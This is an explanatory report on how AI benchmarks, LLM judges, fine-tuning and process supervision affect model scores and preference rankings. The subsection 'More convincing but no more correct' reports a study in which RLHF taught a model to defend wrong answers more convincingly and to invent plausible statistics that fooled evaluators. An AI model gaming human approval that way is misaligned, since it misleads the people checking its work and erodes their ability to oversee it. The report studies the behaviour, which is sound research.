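If the tests work well, the first correlation should be high, which Campbell and Fiske call convergent validity. It should also be higher than the second, which is part of what they call discriminant validity. Here the first is lower than the second, which suggests that the judge's grades depend more on something common to all its grading than on what the developer asked it to grade.

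ARC-Challenge and a preference test resemble the pair in the last row. They differ in both construct and method, so a low correlation between them is unsurprising. The developer would also need the other two kinds of pair to tell which difference is responsible.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to existing benchmarks, which don't form a complete grid. They ran 53 chat-tuned models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than the median model, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on following an output format. One of the latter four was bAbI, where the prompt demanded a one-word answer even though 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words. 47 models scored zero on those 52 questions.

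Desai and colleagues tested how scoring format affects benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). They chose these concepts because each had benchmarks in more than one format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers compared with a key, and free answers graded by an LLM judge. For every pair of benchmarks, they used a regression to predict how similarly the two would rank the models, based on whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format.

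Sharing a format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When Desai and colleagues grouped the formats into two, LLM judge and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

These figures are weak evidence that the use of an LLM judge matters more than what a benchmark tests, because format and concept are badly confounded in this group. All the benchmarks graded by an LLM judge test refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, SGBench-mcq, uses another format. Comparing LLM-judged benchmarks with the rest is therefore almost the same as comparing refusal with reasoning and comprehension. Refusing a harmful request is very different from solving a problem, so the rankings could differ for that reason alone. Desai and colleagues got similar results when they split the models by release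 date and when they changed the judge on some of the benchmarks, but neither check separates format from concept.

The exception, SGBench-mcq, is slight evidence that format affects rankings. Models choose between two options in it, and its ranking was closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of the other refusal tests. But this is only one benchmark, and picking the safer of two options may not take the same ability as refusing a request. The LLM judges in this analysis decided whether a model had refused, not which of two answers was better, so the 0.526 is not an estimate of how far preference tests and exams diverge.

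Desai and colleagues have cleaner evidence from tests of social bias, several of which score gender and race separately. The average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores on the same subject, such as gender, from different benchmarks. This suggests that a test's design can affect how models rank more than its stated subject does, although the benchmarks may also define bias differently.

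### One general ability or several

Desai and colleagues could not distinguish knowledge benchmarks from reasoning benchmarks. Model rankings agreed about as well between the two kinds as within each kind. A second analysis used answers to individual questions to test whether one ability score per model was enough to predict which questions the model would get right, or whether it needed a separate score for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved predictions by 0.011 for pairs of one knowledge and one reasoning benchmark and by 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks. Separate scores therefore helped no more when the pair mixed the two kinds.

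This doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for general ability. If two abilities both improve with size and better training, their scores will correlate across such a group, even if fine-tuning could change one ability without the other.

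Kearns studied a similar problem with factor analysis, which tries to explain many correlated scores by a few hidden factors. The basic model is

$$x=Lf+e$$

The vector x contains one language model's scores on all the tests, and f contains its scores on the hidden factors. The matrix L contains each test's loadings, which measure how strongly the test depends on each factor. The last term, e, covers errors and anything specific to one test. A statistical procedure finds the values that best account for the correlations between tests.

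Kearns reviews earlier studies that found a few broad factors. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and named one factor "comprehension", but it also covered tests of factual knowledge and logic. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.70. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit a set of abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence to 591 models. They couldn't get an acceptable fit, and ended up with two factors, a general one that influenced every test and a narrower one.

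Kearns used a much larger sample, 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. With the standard method, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns concludes that this factor is largely a stand-in for model size. But size accounted for only about 47% of the variation in the factor, and adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of the same size evidently still differ in something that affects most of the tasks.

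Kearns then proposed a different statistical model, which includes size explicitly and transforms the scores so that gains near the top count for more. On a test with four options, a rise from 90% to 95% counts about twice as much as a rise from 80% to 85%. Two large factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variance. A third explained 14% and covered similar tasks to the standard method's second factor, which had explained 16%. Kearns takes the loss of the dominant factor as evidence that it was an illusion caused by ignoring size. However, the transformed scores gave nearly the same three shares (41%, 37% and 14%) when the model left size out. The transformation seems to have made the difference, so the number of abilities an analyst finds depends partly on how they scale the scores.

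The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than the main alternative, 1.156 compared with 1.473. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

Kearns finds that exams with different names often rank a broad range of models in much the same way, and so do Desai and colleagues. Kearns's data can't show whether writing belongs to the same general ability, because none of the 19 tasks requires a written answer.

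### High correlation, opposite winners

Two tests can correlate very highly across many models and still disagree about every pair a developer cares about. In this invented example, three base models (small, medium and large) each have an old and a new version, and each version's preference score is its win rate against one fixed opponent.

| Base model | Version | Exam score (%) | Preference score (%) |
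|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Old | 50 | 30 |
| Small | New | 49 | 40 |
| Medium | Old | 65 | 50 |
| Medium | New | 64 | 60 |
| Large | Old | 80 | 70 |
| Large | New | 79 | 80 |

The correlation across all six versions is about 0.94. Yet for every base model, the new version scores higher on preference and lower on the exam.

The calculation shows how both can be true. The top half of the formula for a correlation multiplies each version's distance from the average exam score by its distance from the average preference score, then adds up the results. Here the total is 1,185. It can be divided into a part that comes from differences between base models and a part that comes from differences between the two versions of each:

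$$1185=\underbrace{1200}_{\text{between base models}}+\underbrace{(-15)}_{\text{within pairs}}$$

The disagreements within pairs hardly affect the overall correlation, because one point on the exam is small compared with the 15 points between base models. If the exam scores within each pair were swapped, so that the new version won on both tests every time, the correlation would rise only from 0.94 to 0.97. A developer couldn't tell from either figure whether the tests agreed about all three updates or none.

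The six versions make 15 pairs, and the two tests agree on which version ranks higher in 12 of them. The other three are the only pairs that compare an old and a new version of the same model.

Real data will rarely be this tidy. When two versions have close scores, some of the disagreement between the tests is just noise. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of models that each got at least 171 of 180 responses right and differed by only one correct response. A second run could easily reverse their order, regardless of the preference test result.

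The correlations reported by Schaeffer and colleagues help someone choose between a 7-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, since the larger one will probably do better on both kinds of test. Comparing models A and B, which share a base model and differ by one point on the exam, requires evidence from similar pairs, where someone has scored a model on both tests before and after a change in its training.

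## When fine-tuning makes answers more popular, what happens to multiple-choice scores?

Fine-tuning can make readers strongly prefer a model's answers while its multiple-choice scores barely change. Sometimes the scores rise or fall by several points. A fall doesn't always mean the model has lost knowledge, because fine-tuning also changes how the model answers, and the scoring procedure may not suit the new way of answering.

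### What a small amount of training can change

Meta pretrained LLaMA, its open model from 2023, on about a trillion tokens. One popular fine-tuned version used 4.8 million more, or about one for every 200,000 in pretraining. That is too little text to contain much of the model's information about minerals or history, but it's enough to demonstrate the sort of reply people want.

Base models often do something other than the task they are given, even when they are able to do it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes an example in which the base model GPT-3 was asked what a list in a short program was for and replied with four lettered answer options, as in a multiple-choice exam. The fine-tuned version explained the list, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time,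 so it already had at least some of the ability.

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that fine-tuning mainly changes which knowledge a model expresses and in what form. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reviews the arguments for it. About 1,000 examples can turn a base model into a good assistant, and developers can often adapt a model by training less than 1% as many parameters as it has. Sometimes a carefully written prompt is enough, without further training. Critics reply that on many tasks models keep improving as developers add more fine-tuning data, which would be odd if fine-tuning only brought out abilities the models already had.

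If the hypothesis is right, a little fine-tuning should raise preference scores quickly and leave exam scores roughly where they were.

### The Vicuna models

Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA with two sets of models fine-tuned from it. Alpaca was trained on answers written by an OpenAI model, and Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. GPT-4 graded each model's MT-bench answers out of 10, one at a time.

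| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU (%) | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna 7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna 7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna 13B, all conversations | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |

Fine-tuning the small model on about 3,000 selected conversations more than doubled its MT-bench score but added only 2 points on MMLU. Using all the conversations, 77 times as much text, added another 10 points on MMLU and almost nothing on MT-bench. The two tests can also rank models in opposite orders. The larger LLaMA scored nearly 10 points higher than the lightly trained Vicuna on MMLU, but less than half as high on MT-bench.

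The 3,000 conversations had the effect that the hypothesis predicts. The later 10-point gain is harder to explain, because 370 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations contain plenty of facts that the model could have learned. But LLaMA 7B started only 10 points above guessing, so its initial score may have understated its knowledge, and part of the gain may have come from getting better at answering exam questions. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the scores alone.

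### Imitating ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used much the same kind of data but found no gain on exams. They fine-tuned LLaMA and the older GPT-2 on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from shared conversations. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet none of the models trained on this broad mixture improved on MMLU or the other benchmarks, and some got worse.

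After the training, LLaMA imitated ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before the training and 81% afterwards. A second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. GPT-4 classified 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before the training and 98% afterwards. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method with an introduction, a list and a closing summary much like ChatGPT's, but got the content wrong.

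Gudibande and colleagues also used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions without answer options. LLaMA 13B scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 after fine-tuning on the conversations. A separate copy scored 27 after training on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the test. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

The fall from 20 to 15 does not necessarily mean the model lost knowledge. The scoring required an exact match with the key, as it did for TriviaQA in the study by Chen and colleagues, so a correct answer in a full sentence would have scored zero. The 6,000 short pairs are also unlikely to have contained the answers to most of the test questions, so they probably mainly taught the model to answer briefly from what it already knew. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational data and the benchmarks, and they describe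 fine-tuning as a way to train a model to extract its own knowledge.

That doesn't explain why Vicuna gained on MMLU from similar conversations. One possible reason for the difference is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Gudibande and colleagues report a rate of 0.002, about 200 times the rate OpenAI used when it fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on sample answers. A rate that high could overwrite useful knowledge, but this is only a guess because suitable rates vary between models and training setups.

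### The alignment tax

The imitation models learned by copying answers, whereas human-feedback training rewards a model for answers that people like. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sample answers, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and then trained the fine-tuned model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

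The first version of this training, though, lowered scores on several public benchmarks. OpenAI called this drop an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing pretraining text into the human-feedback stage. The results below are for the largest models, which were given several solved examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3 | Human feedback only | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
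| HellaSwag | Choose how a passage continues | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | Say whether one statement follows from another | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SQuAD v2 | Write a short answer from a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Write a short answer from a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| WMT 15 | Translate French into English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The large losses are on tasks where the model writes its answer. Scores on HellaSwag, which is multiple choice, fell by only 3 points, and scores on RTE, a yes-or-no test, rose by 10.

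SQuAD and DROP supply a passage with the information needed, so forgotten facts can't easily explain an 18-point fall on SQuAD. The model may have read less carefully, or it may have phrased its answers differently. Both benchmarks use a score called F1, which measures word overlap with the key:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of the model's words that appear in the key, and R is the share of the key's words that appear in the model's answer. One DROP question asks which age group was the second largest in a city, and the key is "25 to 44". The reply "That was people aged 25 to 44" contains all three words of the key, so R is 1, but only three of its seven words match, so P is 3/7. This reply is correct but scores only 0.6. A model that learns to answer in sentences will lose points this way repeatedly.

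To mix in the pretraining text, OpenAI added a term to the quantity that the training maximises:

$$E\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E\!\left[\log\pi(z)\right]$$

The reward model gives the score r to an answer y to the prompt x. The function π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, and π₀ is that probability before this stage of training. The coefficient β sets the penalty for drifting away from π₀. The last term, which is the addition, rewards the model for predicting ordinary text z, and γ sets the weight of that reward.

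In tests on the smallest model, raising the drift penalty β to even 100 times its usual value did not recover the benchmark losses, and it lowered the answers' reward-model scores. Adding pretraining text recovered most of the losses with little effect on how contractors rated the answers. So at least for InstructGPT, fine-tuning could make answers more popular without lowering benchmark scores much. The recovery doesn't show what the model had lost, because training on ordinary text could restore its knowledge or its tendency to continue a text in the expected format.

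A year later, OpenAI found almost no average change with GPT-4. It gave the model the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after human-feedback training, and the average score went from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed a lot. Thirteen rose and 15 fell, with microeconomics dropping from 90.0% to 76.7% and chemistry rising from 58.3% to 71.7%. Much of this could be chance, because many of the exams are short. For example, GPT-4's rise from 20% to 32% on a 25-question mathematics contest was a gain of three correct answers.

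The prompts included worked examples with explanations, which showed the version without fine-tuning what kind of answer to give. That makes the comparison a fairly good test of knowledge and reasoning, because format affects the scores less. OpenAI didn't compare the two versions on written answers because it thought its prompts would favour the one trained to follow instructions.

The training did change GPT-4's option probabilities. Before it, answer letters with a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Afterwards, the probabilities matched accuracy much less closely, which is another reason to be careful with letter scoring after fine-tuning.

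### Training data that suits one test

In each of these cases the developer wanted better conversation. Developers can also fine-tune for benchmarks, which may make the answers less popular. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches using open 7- and 30-billion-parameter models from MosaicML, where most of the team worked.

One training set was LIMA, which has 1,000 carefully chosen questions with answers several paragraphs long. The others were MosaicML's Instruct sets, which have over 56,000 examples each and mostly short answers. MosaicML had designed these partly to raise scores on traditional benchmarks. Jha and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on 34 benchmarks and on 300 open-ended prompts, with GPT-4 judging the open-ended answers.

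The LIMA versions won the preference tests, although the Instruct versions did better on the benchmarks. At 30 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the LIMA version to the full Instruct version 60.7% of the time. At 7 billion, it did so 54.7% of the time, close enough to half that chance may have contributed. LIMA's answers tended to be longer and to use bullet points, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's preference may simply reflect the extra length.

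The content of the data mattered more than the amount. Fine-tuning on a random 1,000 examples from the larger model's Instruct set gave about the same benchmark scores as using all 56,200, but GPT-4 preferred the LIMA version to the 1,000-example version 79.5% of the time. So few examples can hardly have taught the model much about the subjects of 34 benchmarks, but they probably taught it to handle the type of question the benchmarks use. This suggests that a gain in benchmark scores can depend on format as much as a gain in popularity does.

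Combining the two sets largely removed the conflict. Models trained on LIMA plus at most a few thousand Instruct examples scored very close to the full Instruct versions on the benchmarks. GPT-4 chose the smaller combined model's answers over those of its LIMA-only version 65.1% of the time, and the larger one's 46.7% of the time. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned only once on each set, so it's hard to know how much these win rates would vary if they repeated the training.

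OpenAI had seen something similar when it fine-tuned one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large collections of benchmark-style tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. By OpenAI's count, answering questions and classifying text made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

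### More convincing but no more correct

If answers become more popular while the exam score stays flat, they may be better in a way the exam doesn't test, or the model may have become more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations by giving the model two-option questions about long passages and having it choose an option and argue for it. Every answer therefore had both an exam score and a piece of writing.

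"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" started with a small Llama 2 model that could already write arguments for its answers to questions about a passage, and trained it with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They could look at the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time.

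After the training, people accepted the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, while the share of correct answers barely rose. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after, people accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before the training and 70.2% afterwards. The share of answers that people accept depends on both kinds of answer:

$$\text{approval}=c\,t+(1-c)\,f$$

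Here c is the share of answers that are correct, t is how often people accept a correct answer, and f is how often they accept a wrong one. If c stayed at 60% and t did not change, a rise in f from 0.467 to 0.702 would raise approval by 9.4 points. The 60% is invented, but the calculation shows that more convincing errors alone could account for a gain of this size.

The model's arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and its made-up evidence more believable. In one case it invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's accuracy did improve, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The model could therefore have improved, and the original reward was why it hadn't.

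The experiment shows that approval of a model's answers can rise while its exam score stays flat, without its explanations getting better. It doesn't show that most fine-tuning that makes answers more popular works by persuasion. It used a model with 7 billion parameters and hurried readers, who judged one answer at a time instead of choosing between two.

### The hypothesis on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now several years old. More recent experiments support part of the superficial alignment hypothesis but cast doubt on the word "superficial".

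Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to make the hypothesis measurable. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then ask how much shorter the program gets when it can use a pretrained model:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, and C(T_δ | θ) is the shortest length when the program can use the model's parameters θ. The difference is the information the model contains about the task. Fine-tuning sets and prompts both count towards the program's length, so the formula puts different ways of adapting a model on one scale. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that scores at least δ is an upper limit on it.

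The experiments covered three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, translation and following instructions. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a photograph on a website, were enough for strong results on some of the tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers' fine-tuning, far shorter programs reached the same level.

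So pretraining seems to supply most of what a model needs for a good result. But gigabytes are a lot of information when the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes in a common format, so the best results may require far more than a choice of style. The shorter programs after fine-tuning are also ambiguous, because they would appear whether fine-tuning made an existing ability easier to use or added a new one. Also, none of the three tasks mainly tests factual recall.

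*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used probes to study six open base models and their fine-tuned versions. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. If a probe succeeds where the model's own answer fails, the model contains the information but its answer doesn't reflect it.

This happened with statements containing a negation. The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models could do so in their answers only after fine-tuning. Someone who had seen only the answers would have concluded that fine-tuning had taught these models new facts or the meaning of "not".

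Fine-tuning can also make answers worse without removing the information needed to answer correctly. When Laubrock asked the models whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, their answers were inaccurate, although probes again distinguished the two well. On average, fine-tuning made the answers even less accurate. In another experiment, he added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but it now tended to label human chat messages as AI-written and AI chat messages as human-written.

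Laubrock considers his results largely consistent with the hypothesis with regard to how the model represents the text. But in the two models where he could follow the authorship judgments through each stage of training, the changes responsible were in the early layers of the network, well before it produces an answer. Fine-tuning had changed more than the final wording, and it could greatly raise or lower accuracy.

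Benchmark scores and popularity can also rise together, as they mostly did among the ten fine-tuned models in *RSI Arena*.

### Flat scores, lost knowledge and changed formats

When fine-tuning makes a model's answers more popular, its multiple-choice score may stay flat, fall because the model lost knowledge, or fall because its answer format changed. Different evidence points to each of these cases.

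A flat total score can hide changes in a model's answers, so the answers need to be compared question by question. If they are nearly the same as before, the model's knowledge probably hasn't changed much, and the gain in popularity came from something else. If the model now gets 60 questions right that it used to miss, and misses 60 that it used to get right, it has changed considerably despite the flat total. GPT-4's exam averages would look the same in either case.

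If a model has lost knowledge, it should fail however it is tested, including when the prompt contains solved examples, when the question is reworded, or when a person marks the answers and ignores their phrasing. It should also make related mistakes in longer answers. A probe that worked on the base model but fails on the fine-tuned one would be further evidence of loss. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may still be unable to use it.

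If the answer format caused the drop, the score should recover when the evaluator changes the format but not the model. It largely did when Chen and colleagues added examples to the prompt. Yamamoto and Kawahara found that a little further training on unrelated text can also bring out knowledge that the format had hidden.

Multiple-choice scores overstate how much ability a fine-tuned model recovers with a new prompt, because some of its correct answers are guesses. Suppose a fine-tuned model misses 100 four-option questions that its base model got right, and then gets 30 of them right with a new prompt. Guessing would produce about 25 correct answers, so the model has recovered very little. The base model will also have guessed some of the original 100 correctly, and would miss a few if retested with a different prompt. The evaluator should therefore test both models with the new prompt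 and compare how much each one's results change.

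## What does process supervision teach, and which test would show it?

Process supervision teaches a model to write steps that its grader approves of. In mathematics these are mostly correct lines of working, and in an essay they are paragraphs that suit the outline and the question. A judge in a preference test reads the steps, so better ones can win votes directly. The ARC-Challenge score reflects this improvement only if better steps lead the model to choose a different option, and under letter scoring the model writes no steps.

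### From step labels to a reward model

The best-known form of process supervision comes from mathematics. Lightman and colleagues followed up a comparison by Uesato and colleagues, using a stronger model, harder problems and much more human feedback. People read model-written solutions and labelled each line positive, negative or neutral. A neutral line might be technically valid but misleading, or a poor way to proceed. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

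The labels then served to train a process reward model, which reads a solution and estimates, after each line, the probability that the line is correct. The score for the whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

$$\text{score}=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_T$$

One of the problems concerns a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. Calling the numerator x gives a denominator of 3x − 7, and then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. Suppose the reward model gives these four lines probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98. The score is 0.92. Another solution makes a slip in the third line, writes 5x = 6x − 7, and concludes that x = 7. If its lines get 0.99, 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90, the score is 0.04. One bad line ruins the score however good the others are. (The probabilities are invented.)

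Lightman and colleagues used the step labels only up to the first mistake. These labels therefore give more information than a single label on the whole solution only when the solution is wrong, because they also identify where it went wrong.

A developer can use such a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many solutions written by the language model, or to train the language model by using the scores as rewards. Lightman and colleagues tested only selection. Their method solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat a reward model trained only on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from newer mathematics and science exams, with 100 solutions to each, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

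Selecting among a language model's answers does not change the model, so a single answer from it is no better than before. Model B was trained, so evidence from selection applies to it only indirectly.

### One bad paragraph in three

Process supervision may have another advantage for long texts. If a report has nine good paragraphs and one bad one, a single score for the whole report doesn't show which paragraph is bad. Working out which part of an answer earned or lost the reward is called credit assignment, and Xu and colleagues use this problem to argue for rewarding paragraphs separately.

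In this kind of training, the model writes several versions of a text, and the training procedure makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. For paragraph t, the two methods change the parameters by

$$\hat g_{\text{outcome},t}=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,(r_t+R_{-t})$$

$$\hat g_{\text{process},t}=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,r_t$$

$a_t$ is the paragraph, $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the paragraph. The factor they share, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, is the direction to move the parameters θ to make the paragraph more probable. The number that follows sets the size of the move and, if negative, reverses its direction. The paragraph's own reward is $r_t$, and $R_{-t}$ is the sum of the rewards for all the other paragraphs.

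The rewards below are invented for a three-paragraph explanation of the tides whose second paragraph is muddled. They are relative to an average paragraph in the same position.

| Paragraph | Own reward | Other paragraphs | Outcome supervision multiplies by | Process supervision multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Moon's pull | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| 2. The second high tide (muddled) | −1.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
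| 3. Why tide times shift each day | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The explanation as a whole is slightly better than average, so outcome supervision makes all three of its paragraphs more probable, including the muddled one. Process supervision makes the muddled paragraph less probable.

Over many explanations, outcome supervision would still tend to correct a muddled second paragraph, because such a paragraph lowers the total reward on average. But variation in the other paragraphs' rewards makes this effect harder to detect. If the paragraphs' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, each paragraph accounts for a third of the variation in the total for a three-paragraph explanation, and only a tenth for a ten-paragraph report.

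Process supervision also removes some things that are useful. If paragraph 2 introduces an idea that paragraph 3 depends on, paragraph 2 should get part of paragraph 3's reward, but the second formula gives it none. Xu and colleagues partly compensate by scoring how well each paragraph fits the text before it. That score goes to the later paragraph, though, so the earlier one still gets no credit for introducing the idea.

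One version of the training tested whether noise was the whole problem. It scored each paragraph separately but rewarded every paragraph with the total, using more samples to reduce the noise. On a test of report writing, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 33.42 with ordinary outcome rewards, 34.16 with the totals and 35.61 with separate rewards. This suggests that separate rewards do more than reduce noise, although the extra samples don't eliminate it.

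### What the report-writing scores show

The test was DeepResearch Bench, which has 100 requests for research reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the reports from 0 to 100. The same model had also supplied the training rewards, scoring each section from 0 to 5 for flow, relevance to the request and fit with its heading.

| Model | Untrained | One reward per report | One overall score per section | Three scores per section |
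|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 33.42 | 34.55 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 36.03 | 36.48 | 38.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.09 | 27.60 | 29.55 | 31.16 |

For Qwen3-32B, outcome rewards gave almost no improvement, while section rewards added about 3 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to finer credit assignment, but for this model, moving from one reward per report to one per section added only 0.45 points. Replacing the single overall score with the three specific ones added another 2.36. In the two smaller models, the two changes contributed more equally.

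The choice of criteria matters. When Xu and colleagues left out the score for addressing the request, Qwen3-32B finished at 35.03, below its starting score. None of the three criteria measures whether a statement is true. Every model also had the same reference documents and instructions to use nothing else, so the models had little need to recall facts. A model's score on this test could therefore rise a lot without the model learning any science, and might not fall if it forgot some.

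Using one grader throughout isn't quite fair, because the untrained model had no practice at writing what Gemini scores highly and the other versions did. Xu and colleagues argue that any bias affects every version equally, but they also had a second model, Qwen-A30B, regrade the reports from Qwen3-8B. It ranked the versions in the same order, but the process-supervised version's lead over the untrained model shrank from 6.1 points to 2.3, and its lead over the outcome-supervised version from 2.2 to 1.2. The two graders disagreed most about readability and insight. Gemini gave the process-supervised version about 8 points more than the untrained model for readability and 6.8 more for insight. The second grader gave it only 0.8 points more for readability and the same score for insight.

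Three people also ranked the reports for all 100 requests, but the published average ranks of 2.72 (untrained), 2.41 (outcome supervision) and 1.84 (process supervision) can't all be right. If readers put three reports in strict order, the average ranks must add up to 6, and these add up to 6.97. The paper's appendix also gives win rates: the process-supervised version beat the outcome-supervised one in 56% of comparisons and the untrained model in 60%, and the outcome-supervised version beat the untrained model in 56%. A version's average rank is 1 plus its chance of losing to each of the others, so the win rates imply

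$$1+0.44+0.40=1.84,\qquad 1+0.56+0.44=2.00,\qquad 1+0.60+0.56=2.16$$

for process supervision, outcome supervision and no training. Readers still preferred the process-supervised reports, but by much less than the published ranks suggest. Even if all 300 rankings were independent, a 56% win rate would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and three people ranking the same reports are not independent.

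Layout may account for some of the preference. In Xu and colleagues' printed examples, the process-supervised model uses bold labels and bullet points, while the outcome-supervised model writes a dense paragraph. They regard the former as better organised, and for a long report it may be. But many LLM judges reward this kind of formatting even when the content is the same.

### Rewarding the reasoning before the answer

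Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and a developer can reward that reasoning as well as the answer. Rewarding reasoning is harder for open questions than for mathematics because few steps are simply right or wrong. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores the reasoning as a whole against a checklist. For each training question, GPT-4o compares a preferred answer with a rejected one and lists what the preferred one takes into account, such as the user's constraints. Another model then scores how well the reasoning covers each item.

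Good reasoning and good answers tend to go together, with correlations of about 0.46 to 0.50 in a preliminary test. Simply adding the checklist score to the reward for the answer would therefore pay partly for the same thing twice. Liu, Guo and colleagues reward only the surplus:

$$r_{\text{surplus}}=\max\left(0,\;r_{\text{checklist}}-\alpha\,r_{\text{answer}}\right)$$

The factor α is a running average of the ratio of the reasoning reward to the final-answer reward. If α is 0.5 and the final-answer reward is 0.8, the expected reasoning reward is 0.4. Reasoning with a reward of 0.6 gets a bonus proportional to the extra 0.2, and reasoning with a reward of 0.4 or less gets none.

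They tried this Thinking Checklist Reward on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 compared each model with a version trained the same way but without the checklist. Averaged over three sets of prompts, the checklist version's win rate was 7.7 to 10.9 points higher than the other version's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging one of the three sets, also preferred the checklist version of every model.

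Liu, Guo and colleagues tracked one of the models during training and found that the checklist made its responses longer overall. But final answers on a fourth set of prompts, AlpacaEval 2.0, stayed about the same length, so longer answers probably don't explain the gains. The gains were uneven, though, and Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose only from 16.85% to 16.87%.

In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that models often check and correct their reasoning in mathematics but rarely in writing tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 3,000 examples of reasoning in which the writer finds a fault in a draft and revises it. Then they trained it with rewards, using an LLM judge to compare its answers with good reference answers.

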